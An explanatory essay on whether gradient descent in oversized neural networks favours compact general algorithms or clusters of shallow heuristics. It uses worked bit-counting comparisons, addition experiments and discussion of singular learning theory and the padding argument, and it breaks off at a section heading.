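# One general algorithm or many shallow heuristics: which does an oversized neural network learn?

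## What is being compared, and how to count it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as an image or a line of text is converted to a list of numbers, which passes through successive layers of simple arithmetic to produce an answer. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them using examples with known answers, called the training data. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Gradient descent lowers the loss in repeated small steps. Each step computes which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in that direction. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of the examples, so most papers call the method stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

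A network has zero training loss when it gives the right answer on every training example with full confidence. Many networks are overparameterised, meaning they have far more weights than this requires. Such a network can reach zero training loss in an enormous number of ways. All of them fit the training data perfectly, so something other than the data must determine which one training produces. Researchers call this the learner's inductive bias.

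The question is which of two kinds of solution that bias favors. A general algorithm is one procedure, encoded in the weights, that gives the right answer on every case of a task. A shallow heuristic is a small computation that gives useful answers on only some cases, usually in few sequential steps, and a cluster is a set of these heuristics that together reach zero training loss. An algorithm and a cluster are indistinguishable on the training data but can give very different outputs on other inputs, so it matters which one gradient descent tends to produce, and how this depends on the size of the algorithm and the number and size of the heuristics.

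### Two ways to add

Schoolchildren learn to add whole numbers with a carry procedure. They line up the digits, add the rightmost pair, write down the last digit of the sum, carry a 1 if the sum is ten or more, and move one column left. For 47 + 38, the units give 15, so they write 5 and carry 1. The tens give 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 85. The same few operations work for numbers of any length.

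A cluster of heuristics can add 47 and 38 without carrying. One rule applies when the first number is between 45 and 49 and the second is between 35 and 39, and favours answers from 80 to 88. Another applies when the numbers end in 7 and 8, and favours answers ending in 5. Only 85 satisfies both. With 400 range rules (20 bands of five for each number) and 100 rules for pairs of last digits, a network could add any two numbers below 100, though each rule is trivial and does not perform addition on its own. Extending the scheme to numbers below 1,000 would take 40,000 range rules, but the carry procedure would not change.

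This is close to what researchers have found in some language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B and three other models. A circuit is the part of a trained network that carries out one identifiable computation. One neuron in Llama3-8B became active on subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raised the score of 158, and other neurons with unrelated rules raised it further. A carry procedure can also arise in training. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small network, trained only on multiplication, that built an explicit internal representation of the incoming carry when there was a space before each output digit. The paper describes this as consistent with the findings on large models,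 because their training data never forced a systematic carry. Llama3-8B also reads every number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it has no separate digits to carry between, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model reading one digit at a time might work differently inside.

The lookup table, at the far end of the scale, stores each training example and its answer separately. For convenience, we can treat it as a cluster whose pieces each cover one example. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay on what kind of solution training finds, discusses a small network that learned addition with wrap-around at 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The network first stored the training pairs and much later came to use a compact trigonometric procedure. Its training loss was already close to minimal when it was still storing pairs, so a better fit to the training data cannot explain the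 change.

### Experts with and without a router

The pieces of a cluster can combine in different ways. In the addition example, many rules apply to the same sum and their effects add up. A router could instead assign each input to a piece, for example using one sub-network for sums below 100 and another for larger sums. Here, an expert is any sub-network that handles only some of the inputs, whether or not an engineer designed it.

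The mixture-of-experts architecture is a separate matter because it is a design decision. In the version that *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes, the engineer replaces one block in each layer of a language model with several parallel blocks, called experts, and adds a small router. For every token (a word or fragment of text), the router scores all the experts, runs only the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. The model therefore uses only a few of its many weights on any one token. This design is meant to save computation, and the experts may or may not learn separate skills.

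The experts in a mixture-of-experts model often do not correspond to separate skills. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons of six such models by how much each contributed on text from different domains, including mathematics, medicine and code. Of the top 6.25 per cent of neurons, two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent, while samples from different domains shared only 15 to 24 per cent. So specialised sets of neurons exist, but each set is spread over several experts, and one expert holds neurons that serve several domains. The boundaries between experts still carry some information, because for each domain, 13 to 23 per cent of the experts held most of the neurons that served only that domain. Even so, counting experts would probably give the wrong number of pieces in a cluster.

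Conversely, an ordinary network with no router can behave as though it had one. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) trained plain layers and mixtures of thousands of tiny experts to imitate the middle layer of each of three small language models. On the inputs that layer normally receives, the mixtures imitated it as well as the plain layers did, with fewer active neurons. This advantage disappeared on random inputs with the same mean and covariance.

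That is good evidence of sparse structure in what these layers do, but weaker evidence for clusters of heuristics than it may appear. Boix-Adsera also proves that a mixture of experts can reproduce even the identity function, provided each input combines a few items from a fixed dictionary. The identity function follows one rule for every input, which is to return it unchanged. A layer can therefore split neatly into experts because its inputs fall into types, even if it applies the same computation to all of them.

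### Volume and findability

Comparing an algorithm with a cluster of heuristics requires a measure of size. A network's weight space contains every possible setting of its weights. Many settings produce the same behaviour, so each solution occupies a region of this space, and its volume is the fraction of the space it fills. A solution's size in bits is how much must be fixed in the weights to implement it, and each extra bit halves the volume. For example, a solution that needs ten particular weights to have the right sign and leaves everything else free has a size of 10 bits and fills one part in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, of the space.

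*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) makes this idea precise. Networks begin training with weights drawn at random from a known distribution. A trained network's information content is the negative logarithm of the probability that a single such draw would give a network that behaves like it. For Pythia 31M, a very small language model by current standards, the paper estimates this probability at about one in 10 to the power of 360 million, which is roughly 1.2 billion bits. This estimate counts two networks as behaving alike only if their outputs match almost exactly. A looser criterion, such as equally low loss, would give a higher probability and therefore fewer bits.

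This comparison is related to data compression. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses the total length of a message that transmits a dataset by means of a model, and splits it into bits for the model and bits for the data that the model fails to predict. At zero training loss the data part is empty, so for a general algorithm and a cluster of heuristics, their message lengths can differ only in the bits for the model.

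If volume governs the outcome, learning has a built-in simplicity prior, a tendency to favour solutions of small size before it has seen any data. Lucius argues for this picture in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a published discussion between the researchers Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry. (Solomonoff induction is an idealised learner that gives more credence to hypotheses with shorter programs.) Dmitry replies that gradient descent does not sample weight space fairly. It moves in small steps from its current position, so a solution also needs a path that leads to it. Findability here means how readily gradient descent reaches a solution from random starting weights, whatever the solution's volume.

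Addition shows that the two properties differ. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public challenge to build the smallest transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy. His first attempts, which he delegated to two AI coding tools, had 1,644 and 6,080 parameters (adjustable numbers). By April 2026 the smallest entry with weights set by hand had 10 parameters and made no errors on the test. The smallest listed entry with trained weights had 62. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev and Claude (2026) got a trained version down to 57 (Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic). They attribute the excess over hand-built designs to not knowing the solution in advance.

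Their training runs also show that an algorithm can become easier to find while its size barely changes. With 75 parameters and few practice sums that involved long carries, about one in ten random starts produced a working adder. With 74 parameters and many more such sums early in training, all three starts did.

These parameter counts do not convert cleanly into bits. At roughly eight bits per parameter, 57 parameters would be 456 bits, but the contestants moved a good deal of information out of the weights and into the design, for instance by forcing several parts of the network to share the same numbers. An ordinary oversized network has no such help. The counts still show that a carry procedure can be very small, and that it is harder to reach by training than by hand.

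### A worked comparison

The following calculation is an illustration. It uses round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody measured them in a real network.

Suppose the general algorithm takes A bits and the cluster consists of k pieces of b bits each. Here b includes the bits that connect a piece to the rest, such as its share of a router. The cluster then takes kb bits in total.

The algorithm takes up a fraction 2<sup>−A</sup> of the volume of weight space, and the cluster takes up a fraction 2<sup>−kb</sup>. Volume would be the right score for a learner that draws complete sets of weights at random until one fits the data, because its chance of ending up with each solution depends only on their volumes. Scherlis and Belrose call this learner "Guess & Check".

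Now suppose the learner still guesses blindly but keeps any guess that lowers the loss. Suppose also that each piece of the cluster lowers the loss by itself, as a rule for sums in the eighties would, while the algorithm doesn't help until every bit is in place. Guessing the algorithm takes about 2<sup>A</sup> tries. Guessing the pieces one after another takes about 2<sup>b</sup> tries each, or k × 2<sup>b</sup> in all. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a research post on how networks acquire circuits, notes that guessing 20 parameters correctly at once is exponentially harder than guessing 10 correctly, twice. With one bit per parameter, the first takes about a million tries and the second about 2,000.

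If A = 30, b = 10 and k = 10, the algorithm takes 30 bits and the cluster takes 100, so the algorithm has 2<sup>70</sup> times the volume, a factor of about 10<sup>21</sup>. Blind search needs about 1.07 billion tries to find the algorithm but only 10,240 to find the cluster, so it finds the cluster about 105,000 times sooner. Which solution is favored therefore depends on whether we compare volume or search time.

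In general, volume favours the algorithm whenever A is less than kb. Search favours the cluster whenever A is greater than b + log<sub>2</sub> k, which is the logarithm of k × 2<sup>b</sup>. Between those two values the scores disagree:

| Size of the algorithm (b = 10, k = 10) | Larger volume | Found sooner by blind search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 13.3 bits | Algorithm | Algorithm |
| 13.3 to 100 bits | Algorithm | Cluster |
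| Over 100 bits | Cluster | Cluster |

The zone of disagreement is wide, and adding pieces widens it. Doubling k from 10 to 20 moves the upper edge from 100 bits to 200, but the lower edge only from 13.3 to 14.3. An algorithm falls below the zone only if it is at most slightly larger than a single heuristic.

The search estimate is crude, but we can check it against an old experiment. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest set search programs to find a string of 64 ones. The string was divided into eight blocks of eight bits, and the score rose only when a whole block was correct. One program flipped a random bit at each step and kept the change unless the score fell. It succeeded after 6,179 evaluations on average, close to the theoretical prediction of 6,549. If the score had risen only for the complete string, the program would have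 had to search among some 2<sup>64</sup> possibilities, or about 18 billion billion.

Their formulas give a better estimate for ten pieces of ten bits. The bit-flipping program would need about 30,000 tries, since many of its flips fall inside blocks it has already finished. An idealised searcher that draws a fresh random string every time and keeps each correct block it finds would need only about 3,000, because every draw tests all the blocks at once. The simple figure of 10,240 lies between these, and the cluster's lead is roughly 36,000-fold to 360,000-fold. Splitting a task into separately rewarded pieces does not help every kind of search, however. Two other programs, which also changed one bit at a time but chose the bit by different rules, never found the 64-bit string within 256,000 evaluations.

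### Two corrections

The calculation so far assumes that only one cluster reaches zero loss, but usually many would. In the addition example, the bands could start at 44 instead of 45, or be four numbers wide instead of five. If M different clusters of the same size all reach zero loss, their volumes add up and the cluster side gains log<sub>2</sub> M bits. Closing a gap of 70 bits therefore takes 2<sup>70</sup> clusters. Ten pieces with 128 interchangeable versions each are enough, because they can be combined in 128<sup>10</sup> = 2<sup>70</sup> ways. Different versions of the algorithm add to its volume in the same way, so the comparison depends on how many more versions the cluster has. Heuristics with loose boundaries probably have many more than a procedure in which every step must fit the next, though no general count exists.

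The other correction has the opposite effect, because a larger training set may need more pieces. Suppose each piece takes 10 bits and covers 100 training examples. The cluster then grows by 10 bits for every 100 examples, while the algorithm stays at 30 bits. The two are equal at 300 examples, where the cluster has three pieces, and beyond that the algorithm has the larger volume. At 1,000 examples the cluster has ten pieces, which gives the numbers in the worked case.

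Blind search finds the cluster sooner until k × 2<sup>10</sup> reaches 2<sup>30</sup>, which takes about a million pieces and so about 105 million examples. The two scores therefore disagree between 300 and 105 million examples. Addition can supply that many examples, since five-digit addition alone has 10 billion different questions, as *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) points out.

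Whether k grows with the data depends on where the new examples fall. Another thousand sums of numbers below 100 would fall within bands that the 500 rules already cover, so they would require no new rules, whereas sums of larger numbers would. More data therefore counts against the cluster only to the extent that the new examples differ in kind from the old ones. The figure of "100 examples per piece" is a placeholder for a property of the dataset that someone would have to measure.

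### What the calculation leaves out

The formula kb counts every heuristic's bits in full, which assumes that no two heuristics share parts. Real networks reuse parts. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes an image classifier in which the same edge detectors feed the circuits for wheels, faces and buildings. Suppose that eight of the ten bits in each heuristic do a job that all ten heuristics need, such as reading the digits. The network then has to fix those eight bits only once, so the cluster takes 28 bits instead of 100. That is fewer than the 30 bits the algorithm takes, so the cluster now has the larger volume too. Sharing also blurs the distinction between one algorithm and many heuristics, since a cluster that shares most of its parts begins to look like one procedure with many branches.

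Partial credit helps the algorithm instead. The search estimate was based on the carry procedure bringing no benefit until it was complete, which is false for addition. A network that adds each column and ignores carries gets roughly half the digits right, because only about half the positions receive a carry. If a 30-bit algorithm could be built in three 10-bit stages, each of which lowered the loss once complete, blind search would find it in about 3,000 tries, sooner than it would find the ten-piece cluster. Search time therefore depends less on the algorithm's total size than on the size of the largest part that brings no benefit until it is complete.

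Experiments on addition support this, with complications. In Zarechnev and Claude's runs, the network first got 50 to 70 per cent of digits right but almost no complete sums, as one would expect from column-by-column addition without carries. Then the share of fully correct sums rose from near zero to over 90 per cent within a few thousand steps. The network learned the column sums early and easily, and it seems to have learned the carry all at once. The order of learning also need not follow the order of the procedure. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that transformers learn to add from the most significant digit down to the units, although carries move in the opposite direction. Breaking the school method into steps and assigning bits to each would not have predicted this order.

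Gradients are the largest omission. A blind searcher learns only whether each try worked. Gradient descent gets a direction for every weight at every step, often long before any piece is complete, so it can reach solutions that guessing never would. For example, gradient descent trained Pythia 31M, which is far too large for blind search. Even if the model's 1.2 billion bits divided evenly into a million separate pieces, each piece would have about 1,200 bits, and no computer could make 2<sup>1,200</sup> tries.

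However, this does not help equally in every case. Parity is the task of telling whether a hidden selection of input bits contains an odd number of ones. It has a very compact solution, but gradient descent provably fails to find it in the standard setting, as Dmitry notes in the exchange among Lucius and colleagues. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues more generally that even for a single circuit that cannot be divided further, ease of learning depends on the shape of the loss around it as well as on the number of parameters to get right. Two pieces of ten bits each have the same b, but gradient descent may find one much sooner than the other.

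## The view that a compact algorithm wins because more weight settings encode it

If training ended at each solution with a probability proportional to its volume, regardless of how easy the solution is to find, an oversized network would favour a compact algorithm over a bulky cluster of heuristics by an enormous factor. This would happen even though nobody built in a preference for compactness. The argument that volume favours compact solutions is mathematical and older than deep learning, but experiments are needed to show whether real training follows volume.

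### Solomonoff induction and the padding argument

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting the next item in a sequence, now called Solomonoff induction. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis and discards those whose output contradicts the items seen so far. Each remaining program's prediction gets a weight that halves for every extra bit of program length. After 0101010101, a short program that repeats "01" outweighs a longer one that prints those ten digits and then continues with ones and zeros in no regular order, so the method predicts 0. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

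*Deep learning as program synthesis* points out that, on any sequence, the recipe's total error exceeds that of any other computable predictor by at most a constant that depends only on that predictor's complexity. However, no finite procedure can carry out the recipe. Hirahara and Nanashima constructed a version that runs in a reasonable time, but only on the assumption that a computer can usually calculate a time-limited form of Kolmogorov complexity quickly.

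The rule that each extra bit halves a program's vote follows from choosing strings uniformly at random, with no preference for short programs. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a clean version of this padding argument. Suppose a computer reads strings of a fixed length, say 100 bits, and ignores everything after the first END marker. A coin toss sets each bit. A program that takes 30 bits, including the marker, leaves 70 bits that can have any value, so 2<sup>70</sup> different strings run it. Only one string runs a program that takes all 100 bits. The short program is therefore 2<sup>70</sup> times as likely to come up, although every string is equally likely. The worked comparison of a 30-bit algorithm with a 100-bit cluster gave the same factor, because volume depends on the number of free bits.

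Buzaglo and colleagues also show that short programs lose their advantage if the computer accepts only strings that stop at the END marker, because each program then has exactly one string. The advantage therefore exists only where the machine can ignore unused bits. It also depends on adding up the probabilities of all the strings that encode a program. A learner that looked for the single most probable string would not favor short programs, since all strings are equally probable.

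### From programs to weights

In an exchange with colleagues, Lucius Bushnaq applies this argument to neural networks, with weight settings in place of programs. If a network can roughly approximate a general-purpose computer with limited time and memory, a solution that requires fewer details to be specified should leave more of the weights free. Bushnaq called his slides an oversimplified story, but he proved part of it in *From SLT to AIT* (2025).

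The theorem is about an idealised Bayesian learner that starts by treating every weight setting in some region as equally probable. It predicts by a vote weighted by these probabilities, and after seeing each correct answer, it raises the probability of the settings that predicted it well. For any reference setting, the learner's total expected error exceeds the reference's by at most the reference's size in bits, plus a small tolerance for each example. Bushnaq measures that size by dividing the volume of the whole region by the volume of the settings whose outputs closely match the reference's on every possible input, then taking the logarithm.

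If the reference is a 30-bit algorithm that makes no errors, the learner can make about 30 even guesses on yes-or-no questions in its lifetime (leaving the tolerance aside), because each one adds one bit to its loss. Unusually for a theorem of this kind, the examples do not all have to come from the same source, so the bound still holds when new sorts of input appear. But it assumes that the learner keeps receiving correct answers and updating on them. A network whose weights stay fixed after training gets no corrections, so the bound does not limit how often it errs on an unfamiliar kind of input.

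The theorem holds for any function with adjustable numbers, but it does not settle whether short programs take few bits in a given architecture. Bushnaq doubts that they do in general. A family of polynomials meets his definition of a network, and he does not expect a uniform choice among polynomials to behave much like a uniform choice among programs. Transformers that write out their intermediate steps are a better candidate because they can simulate a general-purpose computer, but his attempt at a proof for them did not quite work because of spare neurons. A strongly negative bias (a constant added to a neuron's input) silences a spare neuron, so its other weights can vary widely. But the bias itself is constrained, so every spare neuron adds to the number of bits needed.

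Kaarel Hänni, who pictures trained networks as adding up many small computations, raised a related problem in the same exchange. The padding argument works for programs, but a network is more like a circuit of logic gates. Hänni knew of no proof that choosing uniformly among circuits up to a given size favours simple functions, and suspected that this could be false unless the set-up is chosen carefully.

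*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2026) proves that some training objectives for transformers have a minimum that compresses any dataset as well as possible, up to a constant, as the model's resources grow. This is encouraging about what transformers can represent. But these objectives explicitly include a preference for short descriptions, while the padding argument is supposed to show that this preference arises without being built in.

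### Counting the settings in a two-layer network

Buzaglo and colleagues replaced the analogy with a counting argument. Their learner, Guess & Check, draws complete sets of weights blindly. Let p be the probability that one draw gives a network that is right on every input. On average the learner needs at most 1/p draws, so in effect it chooses from a list of about 1/p networks that could have been fixed before any data was used.

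Now consider a network on that list that errs on a fraction ε of inputs. It passes N random training examples with probability (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−εN</sup>. The expected number of such networks that pass is therefore about e<sup>−εN</sup>/p. That number becomes tiny once N is well above (−ln p)/ε. With an allowance for bad luck, the theorem states that

N > (−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

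examples are enough for an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. One bit is about 0.69 units of natural logarithm, so the number of examples grows in proportion to the solution's size in bits.

To find p, take a network with d<sub>0</sub> inputs, d<sub>1</sub> hidden units (the neurons between input and output) and one output, and let each weight take one of Q values, including zero. Suppose a correct solution needs only d<sub>1</sub>* hidden units. The large network implements it whenever d<sub>1</sub>* of its units have the solution's weights and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero. This condition fixes d<sub>0</sub>d<sub>1</sub>* incoming weights and all d<sub>1</sub> outgoing ones, but the incoming weights of the other units can be anything. So p is at least Q<sup>−(d<sub>0</sub>d<sub>1</sub>* + d<sub>1</sub>)</sup>.

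Suppose a network has 20 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 4-bit weights, so each weight can take 16 values. Suppose also that the algorithm needs 5 units and the cluster needs 50, perhaps as ten heuristics of 5 units each.

| Solution | Weights to fix | Size in bits | Examples that guarantee under 10% error, with 95% probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm, 5 units | 1,100 | 4,400 | 30,600 |
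| Cluster, 50 units | 2,000 | 8,000 | 55,600 |
| Every weight in the network | 21,000 | 84,000 | 582,000 |

Both solutions have to fix the 1,000 outgoing weights, which account for 4,000 bits of each total (4,400 and 8,000). The term for the large network's width therefore cancels in the comparison. This leaves 400 bits for the algorithm and 4,000 for the other solution, so the algorithm's guaranteed volume under this count is 2<sup>3,600</sup> times as large.

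In deeper networks, the count of fixed numbers depends on the width of the layers. Each unit that a solution uses in a middle layer receives signals from every unit in the layer below, and needs a zero weight for each idle one. With 1,000 units in every layer, a solution that uses 5 per layer has to fix 5,005 numbers in each middle layer, and one that uses 50 has to fix 50,050. Many practical designs also give each unit its own scaling factor, and setting it to zero switches an idle unit off. The counts are then 2,025 and 4,500. The algorithm still fixes fewer numbers, but its advantage is much smaller, so a fairly minor design choice changes how heavily the count penalises a wide solution.

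Buzaglo and colleagues also asked how small a solution would have to be for their theorem to account for the accuracy of real image classifiers. For ResNet-18, a standard classifier with an error of about 30 per cent on the ImageNet photo collection, the solution would have to be a network with one eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 parameters. They could not check whether a solution that small exists, because ordinary training might fail to find it even if it does.

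### The rivals that the count leaves out

The main limit of this result is that it gives a minimum volume for the small solution but does not measure the volume of every rival cluster. In the illustration, the count covers one 50-unit cluster in one position, and there are many other clusters.

A solution's units can sit anywhere among the 1,000, which adds about 50 bits of volume for the algorithm and about 500 for the cluster. That narrows the gap from 3,600 bits to roughly 3,150. To close the rest, each of the cluster's 50 units would need about 2<sup>63</sup> interchangeable versions. A unit has 20 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, or 84 bits, so only about 21 of those bits could matter. That seems unlikely for a unit that follows a precise rule. It is more plausible for a loose rule and a small training set, which leaves most of the unit's behaviour untested.

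The theorem does limit the combined volume of one class of rivals, the networks that fit the training data but often err on new inputs from the same source. With the 5-unit solution available and 50,000 examples, networks with an error above 10 per cent almost certainly make up less than one part in 10<sup>140</sup> of the volume that fits the data. With 20,000 examples, the theorem gives no limit.

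However, a cluster that handles the whole training range does not belong to that class. The 500 rules for adding numbers below 100 are right on every such sum. If the training and test sums all stay below 100, a network that uses those rules counts as a success under the theorem. It also counts towards p, which includes every network with the right answers, whatever happens inside it. The theorem is therefore good evidence that a random fit will work on similar inputs, but much weaker evidence that it will contain a single algorithm.

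### Continuous weights and wrong labels

Weights in real networks vary almost continuously, so an exact copy of a small solution has no volume in weight space. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, avoid this problem by letting each copied weight vary within a small interval. The small network must be stable, meaning that slight changes to its weights barely change its output. They silence the idle units with strongly negative biases, much as Bushnaq suggested, which leaves the weights leading out of those units free to take any value.

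Suppose a network w units wide and d layers deep solves the task, and the large network is W units wide and D layers deep. After n examples, a randomly chosen large network that fits them has an error rate of at most wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound holds at any depth. Counting the large network's weights would give a bound of about W<sup>2</sup>D/n, so this one is tighter when wd is much smaller than W.

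The factor d matters because a general algorithm often needs several steps in sequence, while a heuristic needs few. An algorithm 5 units wide and 20 layers deep has the same product wd as a cluster 50 wide and 2 deep, so the theorem gives them about the same guarantee. Depth weakens the guarantee because small disturbances can grow from layer to layer. Madhow and Wang give an example of a deep network where disturbances grow only slowly and the factor d almost disappears. The same is probably true of a carry procedure that rounds each carry to exactly 0 or 1, since its errors would not build up.

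Madhow and Wang also allow m of the n training labels to be wrong, so a network that fits all the data has to reproduce the exceptions as well as follow the rule. Their proof adds a patch to the small network. The patch memorises the wrong labels by producing a narrow spike in the output at each mislabelled point. The combined network has enough volume to keep the error of a random fit below about W(wD + m)d/n. The patch is only a device for establishing that volume, and they don't expect a typical network to contain one. The result still shows that a learner can reach zero training loss on data with some wrong labels without giving up the general rule.

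But the guarantee is weak in practice. With a width of 1,000 and 1 per cent of labels wrong, the term for the wrong labels alone is at least 10. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules out no error rate. Madhow and Wang also acknowledge that nobody trains networks by drawing them at random.

### Why simple need not mean short

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that builds on the work of Sumio Watanabe, measures how fast the volume around a solution shrinks as the allowed loss falls, rather than counting fixed weights. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε<sup>λ</sup>, where λ is the learning coefficient. Each halving of ε therefore adds about λ bits to the information needed to specify a setting in that volume. If the loss rises with the square of a change in some weight, that weight adds ½ to λ. If it rises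 with the fourth power, the weight adds only ¼, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

A Bayesian learner with n examples penalizes a solution by about λ log<sub>2</sub> n bits. For two perfect fits with λ values of 10 and 25, the penalties differ by about 150 bits at 1,000 examples and 300 at a million. A comment on Bushnaq's earlier draft, *Proof idea SLT to AIT* (2025), argues that program length contributes only a constant while the λ term keeps growing with n, so it is unclear why one should care mainly about length.

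Of two equally long programs that fit equally well, the one that corrects its own errors can have the larger volume of weight settings. Daniel Murfet's *Simple versus Short* (2024) considers a simulated computer that sometimes misreads a symbol of its program. If one misreading can spoil the output, the loss rises with the square of the misreading rate, and the symbol adds ½ to the program's learning coefficient. A lower coefficient means a larger volume. If the program can recover from one misreading, the loss rises at least with the cube, and the symbol adds at most ⅓. A crude way to get such protection is to run a program several times and take a majority vote.

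Murfet does not discuss clusters of heuristics, but the point about error correction may favour them. In Llama3-8B, many neurons each raised the score of the right answer a little, so an error in one of them would often do no harm. By Murfet's reasoning, more weight settings would encode these overlapping heuristics than their bit count kb suggests. How many more is unknown, and Murfet says it is also unknown whether neural network training favours error correction at all.

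### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse agrees that volume favours simple functions in neural networks, but argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory does not explain why. His example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials up to x<sup>4</sup>. It satisfies the theory's assumptions, but by Skalse's account its parameters have their redundancy in the wrong place, so it favours x<sup>4</sup> over simpler curves through the same point. Whether a learner generalises well depends on the map from weights to functions, and the theory's general theorems hold for good and bad maps alike. He contrasts a polynomial of degree 500,000, which one would expect to generalise very badly after fitting 50,000 points, with a network of 500,000 parameters that learns well from 50,000 images of handwritten digits.

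Murfet was not sure that this example worked, but agreed that such learners exist. He replied that the learning coefficient measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting within a given network, which is different from how complex a function is in the abstract. He also said that singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Another participant objected that complexity relative to the weights is the kind that matters for learning, and that Kolmogorov complexity has little bearing on how a network trains. Skalse later called his own example pathological and said that a low learning coefficient almost certainly goes with simplicity in real networks.

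Skalse's point also applies to the padding argument, and it is consistent with Bushnaq's doubt about polynomials. A solution fills more of the weight space when the given architecture can encode it with few fixed weights. For the networks that Buzaglo and colleagues studied, those are solutions with few units, which do not always have short programs. The addition method taught in school is a very short program because it repeats one step for every digit. An ordinary layered network cannot loop, so it has to build the step again for each digit, and the number of fixed weights it needs grows with the length of the numbers. An architecture that applies the same weights at every position would avoid much of that growth.

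### Deep learning as program synthesis

Zach Furman makes the broadest case for this view in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026). He hypothesises that training amounts to a workable search for simple programs, built from small parts that the network reuses. This would explain why, in a well-known experiment, an image classifier trained once on real labels and once on random ones fitted both but generalised only from the real labels. According to Furman, a short program can produce the real labels, whereas fitting random labels requires something like a lookup table. He also notes that networks with different architectures and starting weights often develop similar internal representations, which would be expected if each task had only a few good programs.

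Neither observation distinguishes an algorithm from a modest cluster of heuristics. A few hundred heuristics can also cover regular data, while random labels require about one piece per example. Furman's argument from depth is more helpful. Mathematicians have constructed functions that a deep network can compute with a moderate number of weights but that a shallow network needs exponentially many to compute. For tasks like these, a cluster of shallow pieces that covers every case would be enormous, so a correspondingly small share of weight settings would encode it. However, many of the known examples are artificial, and a cluster only has to cover the training data.

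Furman's clearest example of a network that switched from storing answers to a compact procedure is addition on a 113-hour clock. However, the training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and Furman himself credits the penalty with driving the switch. The example therefore does not show that volume alone would have been enough.

Furman also describes two gaps in the hypothesis. One is that programs are discrete while weights are continuous. If a network that contains some subroutine changes smoothly into one that lacks it, the program doesn't change at any particular point, so nobody can yet say exactly which weight settings implement a given algorithm. Buzaglo and colleagues count the settings that give the right answers, but that count includes both algorithms and clusters.

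The other gap is that even the fastest known approximations to Solomonoff induction take exponential time, while gradient descent does not. In his replies to readers, Furman accepts that the two must sometimes reach different solutions. A pseudorandom function, for example, follows a compact rule, but its outputs look random to anyone without enormous computing power. A large network can encode the rule in its weights, so a Bayesian learner would find it quickly. If gradient descent could find it in a reasonable time, it would also break the cryptography that depends on such functions. Furman thinks there is a good chance that volume is "like 80% of the story". Dmitry Vaintrob, the third participant in the exchange with Bushnaq and Hänni, thinks that what gradient descent can learn matters even more than volume.

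## The view that shallow pieces win because each can be learned alone

Each step of gradient descent makes only a small change to the current weights, so it never compares complete solutions. On this view, the network therefore accumulates small circuits that each lower the loss by themselves, even if one compact algorithm could have done the whole job with fewer weights.

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* gives this tendency its name. It compares two ten-parameter circuits with one indivisible 20-parameter algorithm. Both solutions use 20 parameters, so volume does not favour either. Training is still much more likely to produce the two circuits, because each lowers the loss without the other. A partial solution also makes competing solutions less likely, because it is easier to improve than to replace.

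Dmitry Vaintrob's objection to volume, in an exchange with Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues, is a broader version of this argument. He says a solution needs a "learning story", a path that leads to it from a typical random start. In his view, training favors efficient solutions, but only among those close to what the network already has. He expects the result to be more modular than the best possible solution, with more parts working side by side. Bushnaq agreed that how easily training can find a solution matters a great deal.

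### Images with two routes to the answer

The low-hanging fruit account predicts that if a task has two solutions of similar difficulty, a network will learn both, or parts of both. The post tests this on images that combine a handwritten digit with a pattern. Digits and patterns were both labeled 0 to 9, and the two labels on an image always matched, so either one was enough to classify it. Effective dimension is a rough count of the independent directions in weight space that matter to a solution, and it was about 100 for each.

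The network learned both routes at similar rates, in separate modules. To check this, the experimenters moved the weights in a direction that preserved the digit circuit and destroyed the pattern circuit. The digit circuit's loss hardly changed. The whole network's loss rose noticeably but stayed at about a tenth of the pattern circuit's loss.

A simple calculation shows why the network gained from having both circuits. Suppose each circuit gives the correct label a probability of 1 on 90 per cent of images and gives all ten labels equal probability on the rest. The loss on each of those remaining images is ln 10, or about 2.3, so either circuit alone has an average loss of 0.23. If the circuits fail independently, both fail on only 1 per cent of images, and the combined loss is 0.023.

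This result fits the prediction but is a weak test of the theory. Neither route was an indivisible algorithm, so the experiment did not compare two small circuits with one that helps only when complete. The calculation also suggests that loss and volume alone could favor keeping both routes.

### Sloped valleys

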